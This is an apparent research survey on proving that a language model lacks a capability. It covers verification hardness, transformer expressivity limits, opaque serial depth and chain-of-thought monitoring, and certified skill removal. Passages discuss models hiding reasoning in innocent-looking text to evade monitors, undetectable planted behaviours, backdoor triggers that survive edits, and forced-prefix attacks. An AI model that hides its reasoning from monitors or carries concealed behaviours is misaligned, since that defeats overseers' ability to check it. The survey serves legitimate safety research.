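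A language model with a limited context is a finite object. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a system that moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. Each state is a possible context, so a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context of K positions has about Tᴷ states. For a toy model with two tokens and a context of three positions, Zekri and colleagues extracted the complete table of probabilities, which has 14 states. Someone with such a table for a real model could in principle answer any question about what it writes, but for GPT-3 the table would have about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries.

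Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take impractical resources, but objects that the guarantee lapses as soon as the system modifies itself. This is true of every certificate that covers only a particular set of weights.

Rice's theorem becomes relevant again when memory is unlimited. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that it could read and write, and showed that the combination can run any program without changing the weights. The later result by Schuurmans and colleagues on Gemini 1.5 Pro needs no external memory, only a chain of thought that can grow without limit. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of their paper titled *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*,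 note that a model that always finishes its answer may, when run in a loop, become part of an agent that never stops. No general method can then predict what the agent will eventually do. Ending the run after a fixed number of steps makes the question decidable again.

Even with unlimited memory, undecidability is rarely the reason a model can't be certified to lack a capability. If the model can run any program, the claim that it lacks the capability is false. Undecidability arises in questions about a particular agent with a particular starting prompt, such as whether it will ever delete a certain file.

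Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build guarantees into a system's design. In their simplest example, a judge checks each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. The system then provably never gives an output that the judge rejects, however the model behaves. But the proof does not establish what the model can do, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the judge.

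### The cost of trying every prompt

Even for very short prompts, running every one is out of reach. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts that are ten tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}.$$

Ten tokens make a short sentence. A trillion computers, each testing a million prompts a second, would need about 3 × 10²¹ years to test every prompt of that length, more than a hundred billion times the age of the universe.

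Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that, in the worst case, a sound black-box verifier has to query every prompt in the set, unless the set has known structure it can exploit.

Testing every prompt is feasible when the set is small. Feng and Stiller trained secrets into language models and ran each model on all 4,096 prompts that a simple grammar allowed. In 30 combinations of model and secret, the model leaked the secret on at least one prompt. A random sample of 256 prompts would on average have missed every leak in about 41% of those combinations. If only one prompt in the set causes a leak, a sample of that size misses it 94% of the time.

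Even a complete test applies only to the way the tester ran the model. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in batches instead of one at a time, the verdict changed for one of 48 combinations. Small rounding differences like those from batching are harmless in everyday use, but a certificate that covers every prompt has to specify them.

### Reaching any output from some input

Hardness theorems concern the effort of finding out whether a forbidden output is possible. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that for a very common design it almost always is possible, provided that one may choose the input vectors freely. The design normalizes a vector before each sublayer (attention, or the small network that follows it) and then adds the sublayer's result to the original vector:

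$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Layer normalization bounds its output, so the result of f is bounded too. Suppose for simplicity that x is a single number and that f adds or subtracts at most 3. Then the output is at most 10 when x is 7 and at least 10 when x is 13. Since the output changes continuously with x, some value of x from 7 to 13 gives exactly 10.

With thousands of dimensions, the same idea requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a ball into itself always leaves at least one point where it was. To reach a target y, one needs an x such that

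$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The right-hand side is bounded in norm, so it maps any large enough ball into itself. Brouwer's theorem then gives a fixed point x, which is the required input. Each block is surjective, so a stack of them is too. "Almost always" allows for exceptional weights that training would practically never produce.

Surjectivity is a stronger property than the tiny probability that softmax gives to every text. A suitable input can make a chosen token the most likely one, so the result also matters for software that never samples. (There are minor exceptions, which depend on how the tokens' vectors lie relative to one another.)

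Jiang and Haghtalab tested the idea on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2's training, and 25 strings of random words. For each target, they adjusted the input vectors until the model's last layer produced it. This worked in all 45 cases, including a 37-word news sentence, and took about ten seconds per token on one GPU.

The surjectivity theorem concerns embeddings in general, but a person who types a prompt can use only the embeddings that belong to tokens. The theorem also does not carry over to the way chatbots write, because Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails when each output vector becomes the next input. The full stack of blocks can move a vector only a limited distance, so the second output must lie near the first, and some pairs of outputs cannot be produced. Nor does the theorem guarantee that anyone can find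 the right input efficiently.

For claims about capabilities, the most important limit is that the attacker has to know the target text in advance. Surjectivity doesn't show that a model has a capability, since a function that returns its input unchanged is also surjective and contains no information about viruses. Jiang and Haghtalab describe one way an attacker could learn something new. Forcing the model to begin with "Sure, the answer is" requires no special knowledge, and the model may then continue with information that it already contained but the attacker lacked.

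The theorem affects how one can write a specification. A verifier replaces the tokens' embeddings with a continuous range. If that range is wide enough, it will include vectors that produce the forbidden text even when no actual prompt does, and the verifier will correctly report a counterexample that no user could type.

### Worst cases and trained models

The hardness theorems concern the worst case. Their proofs rely on networks built to encode a puzzle, and language models aren't made that way. α,β-CROWN settled about 94% of the competition's questions, even though the problem it solves is NP-complete. Developers can also choose designs or training methods that make verification easier, though these somewhat reduce accuracy.

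This reply is right that the theorems exclude a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network, but don't show that any particular model lacks a short proof. On present evidence, the size of language models and the variety of prompts stop verifiers long before worst-case complexity does.

But a certificate has to cover the model about to be released, and a verifier's success with other models does not help if it runs out of time on that one. Some hard cases also do not require unusual weights. Feng and Stiller describe a single fixed transformer that reads a formula and a proposed solution, checks the solution step by step, and writes a forbidden token if it is correct. Certifying that no continuation of a given formula leads to that token is as hard as showing that the formula has no solution. Any language model that can reliably check such solutions raises similar questions,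 which suggests that more capable models will be harder to verify in full generality. Still, verifying a claim about a dangerous task does not necessarily involve solving a problem this hard.

Who trained the model also matters. Cryptographic results cited by Feng and Stiller show that, under certain assumptions, a developer can plant behaviours in a model that no efficient inspection will find. A developer checking its own model may reasonably consider this unlikely, but a regulator or customer who does not trust the developer cannot.

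Computational hardness does not protect against attackers. Jiang and Haghtalab observe that an attacker needs to succeed only in some cases, and that people keep finding ways around models' safeguards even though the general problem is intractable. A verifier has to handle every prompt in the set. It can avoid being wrong by answering "unknown" whenever a case is too hard, but a developer who needs a proof before releasing the weights would not have one.

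## Proofs that an architecture cannot do a task

A verifier's proof covers a single set of weights. Researchers can instead fix only the architecture, such as the number of layers and the length of the vectors, and prove that no choice of weights lets it do a certain task. Such a proof covers every fine-tuned version of a model, however much fine-tuning an attacker does. Several of these proofs exist for transformers, and they are the clearest proofs of an inability so far, although the tasks are rather abstract.

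### Too few bits through one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, study function composition, which means using the result of one lookup to do a second. A prompt gives the mother of each of n people ("John's mother is Helen") and the profession of each of n possible mothers ("Helen is a doctor"). The question is then what profession John's mother has. A single attention layer has to produce the answer at the position of the word "John".

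Everything that reaches this position passes through the layer's H heads, and each head computes a weighted average of vectors of length d. The profession sentences contribute d weighted sums and one total weight to each average, which makes d + 1 numbers per head. If each number has p bits, at most H(d + 1)p bits about professions reach the position. The layer is looking up John's mother at the same time, so the weights don't depend on who she is. The same bits must therefore be enough to determine the profession of any possible mother.

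There are nⁿ ways to give each of n mothers one of n professions, so it takes n log₂ n bits to record a full list. If

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n,$$

then at least two different lists produce the same bits. These lists differ for somebody, say Helen. If Helen is John's mother, the layer gives the same answer for both lists, so one of the answers is wrong. With four people, for example, there are 256 lists, and seven bits can distinguish only 128 of them.

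A layer in a small modern model might have 16 heads, each with vectors of length 128, and use 16-bit numbers. It can pass on 16 × 129 × 16 = 33,024 bits, so it must fail once n reaches 2,875 people. A prompt of that size has 5,750 short sentences, which fit easily into the context window of many current models. With 32-bit numbers, the layer must fail from about 5,300 people. Real layers probably fail at much smaller n, because the proof allows the most efficient possible encoding of the list, whereas attention only computes averages.

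"Fail" here means that the layer gets some questions wrong. For random lists, Peng and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong answer is at least

$$\frac{n \log_2 n - H(d+1)p}{3\, n \log_2 n}.$$

With 10,000 people this is 25%, and it stays below a third however large n is. The theorem therefore allows a success rate of two thirds, but a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability requires a success rate close to zero. A better analysis of the same argument could raise the bound at most about threefold.

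*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) carries the argument over to a single layer of a state-space model such as Mamba.

### Chains of lookups in deeper models

Real models have dozens of layers, and two are enough in principle to answer the question about John, because the first can find Helen and the second can find her profession. But deeper models have a similar limit on longer chains of lookups. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) prove that for any number of layers L, there is a chain that a transformer with L layers cannot complete unless its layers are very wide, but that one with L + 1 narrow layers can.

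The prompt lists the lookup tables in reverse order of use and ends with the question. In the transformers behind chatbots, each position attends only to earlier positions, so the result of one lookup cannot reach the next table, which comes earlier in the prompt. Each lookup also uses a new part of the question, so the positions near the tables cannot combine the tables in advance. Only positions at the end of the prompt can do the successive lookups, one per layer.

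Chen and colleagues apply the counting argument layer by layer. They show that after each layer, the later positions have still received identical information for many different versions of the unused tables. After the last layer, some of the remaining versions have different correct answers, but the model gives the same answer for all of them.

The theorem applies when

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

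where n is now the length of the prompt. For the layer with 16 heads, Hdp is 2¹⁵, so n has to be at least 2 to the power 15 × 16ᴸ. This is about 10⁷² tokens for one layer and 10¹¹⁵⁶ for two. The theorem therefore does not establish that any real model fails on any real prompt. It matters to theorists because it was the first result for several layers that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

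### Circuits with a fixed number of layers

Another group of results compares transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A longer input can therefore have more gates per layer, but not more layers to compute in sequence. These circuits can add, multiply and sort.

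*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that everything a transformer can compute without writing intermediate steps is in TC⁰, provided that the number of bits in each value grows only logarithmically with the prompt's length. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this limit to the way transformers process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which also makes them practical to train at massive scale. They expect similar limits for any architecture that can be trained in this way. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to much higher precision than models use in practice, and *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) surveys versions of the bound for other kinds of attention.

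Under standard conjectures, many useful problems lie outside TC⁰. One is deciding what follows from a long list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Peng and colleagues show that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this reliably for all prompt lengths, unless computers with a tiny (logarithmic) amount of memory can solve every problem that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, which few researchers expect. The same holds for computing the output of an arbitrary circuit from its description. Under a related conjecture, such a transformer also cannot reliably decide whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a given start to a given goal.

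These results apply only to inputs longer than some unknown length. Peng and colleagues mention a similar case from 2020, when Hahn proved that transformers cannot recognise whether a phrase contains an even number of negations. But other researchers then built transformers that do so reliably at every practical length. A transformer's failure at a task also doesn't show that the task is outside TC⁰. Peng and colleagues connect their theorem with language models' mistakes in multiplying long numbers, but multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theorem can't explain those mistakes.

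The conjectures could also be false. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) calls it a central open problem to prove that some explicit problem needs more than polynomially many gates in TC⁰ circuits. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, that the proof still offers no technique for separating the traditional classes. The two companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long 3SAT takes to solve. Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP brought it back to 96%. The refuted hypothesis is not about TC⁰, but a certificate that depends on a conjecture would likewise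 lose its support if that conjecture were refuted.

### How written reasoning lifts the limits

All these limits apply to a model that has to answer at once. When a model writes a chain of thought, each token it writes goes back into the first layer, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. If the model first writes "John's mother is Helen", finding her profession takes a single lookup. Chen and colleagues show that a one-layer model can complete their whole chain by writing L steps. They also cite earlier proofs that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm. That includes all the problems that a model answering at once cannot solve if the conjectures are true.

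Peng and colleagues do prove that a single layer needs many written steps for a long chain of lookups, at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{Hdp}}.$$

However, the constant in the proof is 1/100, so for the layer with 16 heads, the bound stays below one step until n exceeds about 330 million.

These limits don't restrict what a model can help users do, since users can let it write as much as they like, but they may restrict what it can do without leaving a trace. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between points that people can read, such as written tokens. They break the network down into operations on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time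 and then add the results. Adding a million numbers takes twenty steps.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is very hard, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper limit on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand a limit of 11,662 steps for Google's Gemma 3 27B at its maximum text length. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps. They also published a program that computes slightly looser limits within seconds from the architecture alone. The table lists limits computed by program.

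| Model | Upper limit on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14,856 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read its intermediate states | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they cannot | 608,016 |

The last three figures come from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). DiffusionGemma produces a block of text by repeatedly revising the whole block. Its limit is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the intermediate versions count as readable and 28.6 times if they don't, so the result depends heavily on a judgement that isn't mathematical.

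Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to make that judgement more precise. They count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if later changes have not turned it into a code for some other type of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, they estimate the depth as

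$$L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big).$$

With 28 layers, vectors of length 2,048 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the count is 28 × (44 + 17 + 17) = 2,184 steps. Doubling the length of the vectors adds only 112 steps. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps by this count, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

A design change such as latent reasoning could increase depth much faster. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal vectors back into itself without turning them into words, and each step adds the depth of a full run. A thousand latent steps would take the 28-layer example past a depth of two million. Developers do not always disclose enough to calculate the depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.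 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be a significant reason, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

A limit on depth holds for every prompt and every setting of the weights. To prove that a model cannot do a task silently, one would also have to prove that the task needs more steps than the limit allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning as an example of a task that probably needs many sequential steps, but this too depends on conjectures and doesn't yield a number to compare with 11,662.

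A developer could still use the limit to argue that long reasoning has to pass through text, where a monitor might catch it, but that text need not be informative. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as readable even if ordinary training has garbled it, so that developers can calculate the depth before training starts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that fine-tuning could eventually teach a transformer to hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text. But in the 2025 experiments they cite, models that needed a chain of thought to do well struggled to evade a monitor.

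### How much the weights can store

The counting argument for lookups also limits memory. A model with P weights of b bits each has 2 to the power bP possible settings, so training cannot store more than bP bits of random data in it. Suppose a company gives each of a million customers a random 40-bit key and wants to know whether a model with a million 16-bit weights could have memorised them all. The keys take up 40 million bits, but the weights hold only 16 million. The model can therefore reproduce little more than 40% of the keys, however it was trained, provided the prompts contain no information about them.

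An experiment could measure how much a model stores by training it on random data and testing how much it can reproduce. If the result were four bits per weight, the same model would hold about a tenth of the keys. But another training method might store more, so the proven limit would still be 16 bits per weight.

Storage limits can help rule out that a small model has memorized a large random secret, but not that a model has memorized a short recipe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token recipe takes at most about 8,300 bits to store, while a model with a billion 16-bit weights has room for 16 billion.

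### From abstract tasks to dangerous ones

To apply any of these theorems to a dangerous capability, a developer would have to show that the dangerous task contains the abstract one. Arguments from proxy tasks rely on the same weak premise, but it is especially hard to defend here because breaking into a network or growing a virus does not require combining thousands of arbitrary facts in a single step. People do such work over days or weeks, with notes, and the single-step limits no longer apply to a model that can write notes. A tool can have the same effect, since a simple database query can find the profession of John's mother among millions of people.

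Even a proof that holds for every setting of the weights gives less assurance once the weights are published. Such proofs assume that the software runs the layers once, in order, and passes only tokens from one run to the next. Someone with the weights can run the layers in a loop or feed the internal vectors back in, and fine-tune the model to use the extra steps. The result is a different architecture, which the original proof does not cover.

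## Small models in which the removal of a skill was proved

A few researchers have proved that a skill was removed from a trained model, but only with very small models and very simple skills. They used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into steps that people can follow. Once researchers know which parts of a model produce a skill, they can disable those parts and try to prove that the skill is gone. Unlike proofs about an architecture, which hold for every setting of the weights, such a proof applies to one trained model.

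### Shorter proofs from a better understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head and vectors of length 32. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a model on every one. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Adding a fifth number would multiply the number of inputs by 64, so the method soon requires too much computation.

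The models all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copies whatever it attends to into the output, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

This structure allows a shorter proof. Because attention computes a weighted average, a model that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on more complicated ones. The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers, so there are on the order of 64³ cases to check. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% across the models.

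The shortest proofs use the full explanation, for example by treating attention as if it depended only on the size of a number. They take about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guarantee only about 70% accuracy.

The guarantee drops because the explanation leaves out small parts of the computation, and the proof has to assume that they cause the largest possible error, although in the actual models they cause almost none. The attention scores, for instance, come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is roughly a simple pattern plus a small, irregular remainder. When Gross and colleagues assumed that the remainders combine in the worst way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise doesn't build up.

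Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how errors accumulate when a proof replaces each layer with a simplified description:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l \, \varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l.$$

Here εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, eₗ is the error that the layer's description adds, and Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify earlier error. If every layer adds 0.01 and can at most double the error it receives, the limit after twelve layers is about 41, even if the real error never exceeds 0.02.

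Until then, people had written each of these proofs by hand for one kind of model and one task. A crosscoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the values in many layers into a shared set of features, could in principle supply the explanation automatically. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the resulting limits were informative for single layers but not for the whole model. Better explanations help, at least on small tasks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), a more complete account of how networks combine two permutations gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs.

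### Limits from above

These proofs put a lower bound on how often a model succeeds, whereas a proof of absence needs an upper bound. The difference matters a lot in practice, even though an upper bound on successes is mathematically equivalent to a lower bound on failures. To prove that a model usually succeeds, it is enough to find one mechanism strong enough to outweigh everything else. Every input that the proof leaves unsettled counts as a failure, and the guarantee may still be useful.

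A proof of absence has to count unsettled inputs as successes. The shortest proofs for the four-number task leave about 30% of inputs unsettled, and even the longer one leaves nearly 5%. An equally loose proof of absence would show only that a model does the dangerous task at most 30% or 5% of the time, when the aim was one in a million. A tighter proof would have to limit every mechanism that might produce a success, including ones nobody understands.

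Such mechanisms appear in very small models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has published a collection of tiny networks as test cases. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest network its researchers more or less fully understood as of January 2026 had 32 parameters. They had also worked hard on a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. They could explain five of its 16 hidden neurons fairly well, but most of the others were too densely connected.

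ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every possible interaction between the parts of a network, even incidental ones, and it is hard to prove a lack of structure. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of the digits of π, which look random, though mathematicians considered a proof of their randomness out of reach.

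ARC prefers to estimate the model's behaviour by assuming that it has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For the four-number task, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. The assumption is harder to accept when checking whether a capability is absent, because it then means assuming that no unnoticed mechanism produces the capability.

### Certified explanations of larger models

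Several researchers have tried to certify explanations of parts of larger models. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied a model the size of GPT-2 small on the task of closing a quotation with the right mark, single or double. GPT-2's usual components were too hard for a solver to analyze, so Somani replaced softmax with a piecewise-linear alternative, trained the model to do without layer normalization, and swapped an attention head for a short program. A solver then proved in 67 seconds that a circuit with only three connections makes the right choice on each of 1,280 fixed prompts. The proof covers only the rebuilt model, those prompts, and the choice between the two marks.

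Some of Somani's measurements matter more than the proof for showing that a skill is absent. When the circuit ran on its own, removing its one attention head cut the score to 640 out of 1,280, the score expected from guessing. But the full model, before any program was in place, still got 1,256 answers right with this head and another that Somani had selected switched off. The model had another route to the same answer. A part can therefore be provably necessary within a circuit but unnecessary in the full model, so a proof of absence has to exclude every such route. This may involve most of the model. For a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that got every test prompt right included all 144 attention heads.

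Other work certifies that an explanation stays true when the input changes slightly. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated names. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether such a head keeps attending most to the same token when every number in the embeddings moves by up to 0.0005. It proved this for one head on all 60 test sentences and for the other head on only one sentence. Most of the tests used larger movements of 0.001 to 0.002, which are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. For deeper layers, the method estimates part of the error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor, so those results are not proofs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model over continuous regions of inputs.

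Many explanations of language models describe a simpler network that researchers have trained to imitate one part of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how this could mislead a safety auditor. For one request, the simpler network's most active features concerned cultivating a pathogen. After a small rewording that kept the meaning, they concerned workplace culture. The paper also uses a verifier to prove limits on how far such networks can depart from GPT-2's own computation near a given input. The limits were loose in later layers, and not only because of the verifier, since attacks also found large departures there. Inactive pathogen features in the simpler network are therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using information about pathogens.

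### What it means to remove a skill

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves that a particular change to a network removes one skill and preserves another, which certifying an explanation of the network would not establish. No other published result comes as close to certifying that a capability is absent.

In their basic definition, a network has one output for each skill, and a skill is active when its output is above zero. Suppose that skill A is active for every input in a region R, and that someone then edits the network. If g is the edited network, the claim that the edit has removed skill A over R is

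$$g_A(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in R.$$

The claim that the model has preserved skill B means that B's output stays above zero wherever B should be active and at or below zero wherever B should be inactive. The certified radius is how far one can extend the region in every direction while the claim remains true.

To prove removal, Uddin and colleagues use an SMT solver to search R for an input on which skill A is still active. The solver works with exact fractions, but the program that actually runs makes rounding errors. Most of the proofs leave a small margin so that they also hold for that program.

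The edits include switching off neurons (ablation) and adding a constant to their inputs (steering). If the two skills use separate neurons, ablation provably does not affect skill B. Steering is less predictable. In one small constructed network, lowering the inputs of three neurons by 1 removes the skill, lowering them by 2 restores it, and lowering them by 3 removes it again. In one of the transformers, no amount of steering removed skill A without damaging skill B.

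A network can meet this definition of removal and still respond to the input that used to trigger the skill. To measure this, Uddin and colleagues encode the edited network twice and look for two inputs that differ only in the forbidden part but give different outputs. In one transformer, the difference was provably zero. In a small network whose skills were entangled, the largest difference only fell from 63 to 10, but the edit still removed the skill because the response to the forbidden input never crosses the threshold.

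### Where exact proofs stop

The most demanding exact proof concerns a transformer with a single block, two attention heads and vectors of length 8, which reads six tokens. Its attention uses thresholds instead of softmax so that the solver can handle it. Switching off only the heads or only the feed-forward neurons left skill A active. The edit that removed it disables one head and three neurons. The proof covers every sequence of six tokens from the model's vocabulary and every movement of the embeddings by up to 0.0156. Skill B survived, but its certified radius fell from 0.0344 to 0.0125.

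Uddin and colleagues proved that a transformer lacks a skill on every prompt it can receive. To cover all the prompts in one solver query, they let each position hold any weighted mixture of the tokens' embeddings. These mixtures include every real token, so a proof about them also holds for real prompts. When they required each position to hold exactly one token, the solver ran out of time at every size they tried.

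Even with mixtures, the method stops working while the models are still very small. The table shows how long the solver took to prove a claim about skill A in the unedited model, with a limit of 300 seconds.

| Vector length, heads and tokens | Exact embeddings | Embeddings moved by up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, one head, 4 tokens | 32 s | 155 s |
| 8, one head, 6 tokens | 40 s | 230 s |
| 8, one head, 8 tokens | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
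| 12, one head, 6 tokens | 31 s | Out of time |
| 16, one head, 6 tokens | 120 s | Out of time |
| 16, two heads, 8 tokens | Out of time | Out of time |

With eight tokens, the mixtures covered so much more than the real prompts that the solver could no longer prove the claim. GPT-2 small has twelve layers and vectors of length 768, so no plausible increase in the time limit would make this method work on it.

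### A proof about an ordinary transformer

Uddin and colleagues switched to bound propagation with CROWN for a transformer with softmax and layer normalization. The model has two layers, four heads per layer and vectors of length 64. Its input embeddings contain 448 numbers, about nine times as many as in the largest exact proof.

The researchers searched for a set of heads and neurons that produced only skill A, but found none. They instead removed the skill by blocking attention at certain positions, which reduced accuracy on skill A to chance and left accuracy on skill B at 100%. This kind of edit is applied while the model runs, so anyone with the weights could run the model without it.

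CROWN proved that the skill stays removed when the embeddings move by up to 0.0091. An attack first brought it back at 0.03, so the true limit lies between the two. For one of the two claims about skill B, the proof held up to 0.0079 and an attack first succeeded at 0.05. For the other, the figures were 0.0098 and 0.1.

The smallest change a user can make to a prompt is to replace one token. In this model, that moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius of 0.0091. The neighbourhood within that radius contains infinitely many embeddings, but the only one a user could produce by typing is that of the original prompt, and running the model once would show what it does with that prompt.

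The other embeddings matter if an attacker can change the numbers directly, which requires access to the model's internals. But an attacker with that access could change them by more than 0.0091. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that robustness in embedding space differs from robustness to changed prompts, and they do not claim the latter at the scale of frontier models. Bound propagation would probably produce limits that are far too loose if the neighbourhoods were wide enough to reach from one token to another.

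The exact proofs cover all prompts, but only for models with very few possible prompts. One model, which adds numbers modulo 5, has 625. Anyone can run it on all 625, so for typed prompts the proof adds nothing to a complete test.

### Skills that survive every test

Developers usually rely on test scores to show that an edit has removed a skill. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026), disabling a small region of weights reduced three models' scores on a set of programming problems to zero. However, Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite amount of such testing can certify removal over a continuous region.

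The proof shows how to hide a skill between the tests. Suppose that an edited network gives −1 for every input x from 0 to 1, so that the skill is truly gone, and that the two closest tests around a certain point are at 0.500 and 0.510. Three additional ReLUs can then compute

$$\mathrm{tent}(x) = 1000\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.501) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.505) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.509)\big].$$

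This tent-shaped function is zero up to 0.501, rises to 4 at 0.505, falls back to zero at 0.509 and stays there. Adding it to the network's output doesn't change the output at any of the tests. But at 0.505 the output is now 3, and the skill is active from 0.502 to 0.508. The tent can be made narrow enough to fit between any finite number of tests. A search that follows the slope of the output doesn't help either, because the tent is flat outside its band.

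Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not help a tester that follows fixed rules. Someone can run the tester on a network that lacks the skill, record the inputs it tries, and add a tent-shaped bump to the network's output between those inputs. The altered network gives the same answers as the original on every input the tester tries, so the tester approves it.

Uddin and colleagues built such a network with two inputs. It passed tests on a grid of 40,401 points and on 300 random inputs, and a solver confirmed that skill B was intact. But the solver also found an input, in a band 0.0006 wide, on which skill A was still active.

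A skill can survive removal in a small region of inputs even if nobody hid it there deliberately. Uddin and colleagues trained 160 small networks with four or five inputs and edited each one to remove a skill. Three of the edited networks passed every test on a grid and on 1,000 random inputs, but the solver found an input in each where the skill survived. Two million further random inputs all missed the affected regions, which puts their size below about 1.5 millionths of the input space (with 95% confidence). The researchers found no such case in another 160 networks with two or three inputs. Three in 160 is few, but these networks are tiny, and larger ones may have more regions where a skill can survive.

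The theorem does not cover methods that examine the weights, so it does not apply to the solver. It also does not cover random testing, because nobody can place a tent between tests without knowing where they will be. Random tests can still miss a narrow tent, but they support the weaker claim that the surviving region is probably small.

The theorem also requires a continuous region, but prompts of limited length form a finite set, which one could in principle test in full. Testing every prompt of realistic length is infeasible, so in practice the conclusion is much the same, though it doesn't depend on the tent.

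### What a proof about outputs leaves out

Even a perfect proof about a model's outputs would not show that the knowledge behind a skill is gone. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any model, one can build another that gives the same outputs on every input but also contains all the internal features of a model with the skill. The extra features connect to the output with weights of zero, so they have no effect until somebody changes those weights. A simpler example is an image classifier with the output for one class deleted. The classifier never names that class again, but its hidden layers are unchanged.

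One experiment used image classifiers with a backdoor, which makes a classifier give a wrong answer when a hidden trigger is present. Editing a single layer reduced the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. The earlier layers still detected the trigger, and one to ten steps of further training restored the backdoor. A certificate of removal for the edited weights would not cover the retrained ones.

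Bhattacharjee and colleagues can prove that deleted training data no longer affect a model, but only for models with fixed, handwritten features. In these models, the training data affect the weights only through a few sums and some choices based on them. Subtracting a deleted example from the sums, and rechecking any choice that this could change, gives exactly the model that training without the example would have produced. This worked in all 2,400 deletions they tested. The models are weak, with 49% accuracy on a standard set of images on which the edited classifiers' architecture is far more accurate. Removing data also doesn't guarantee that a model loses a skill. When the researchers knew only a tenth of the poisoned images and retrained the backdoored classifiers without that tenth, the trigger still worked 76% to 100% of the time.

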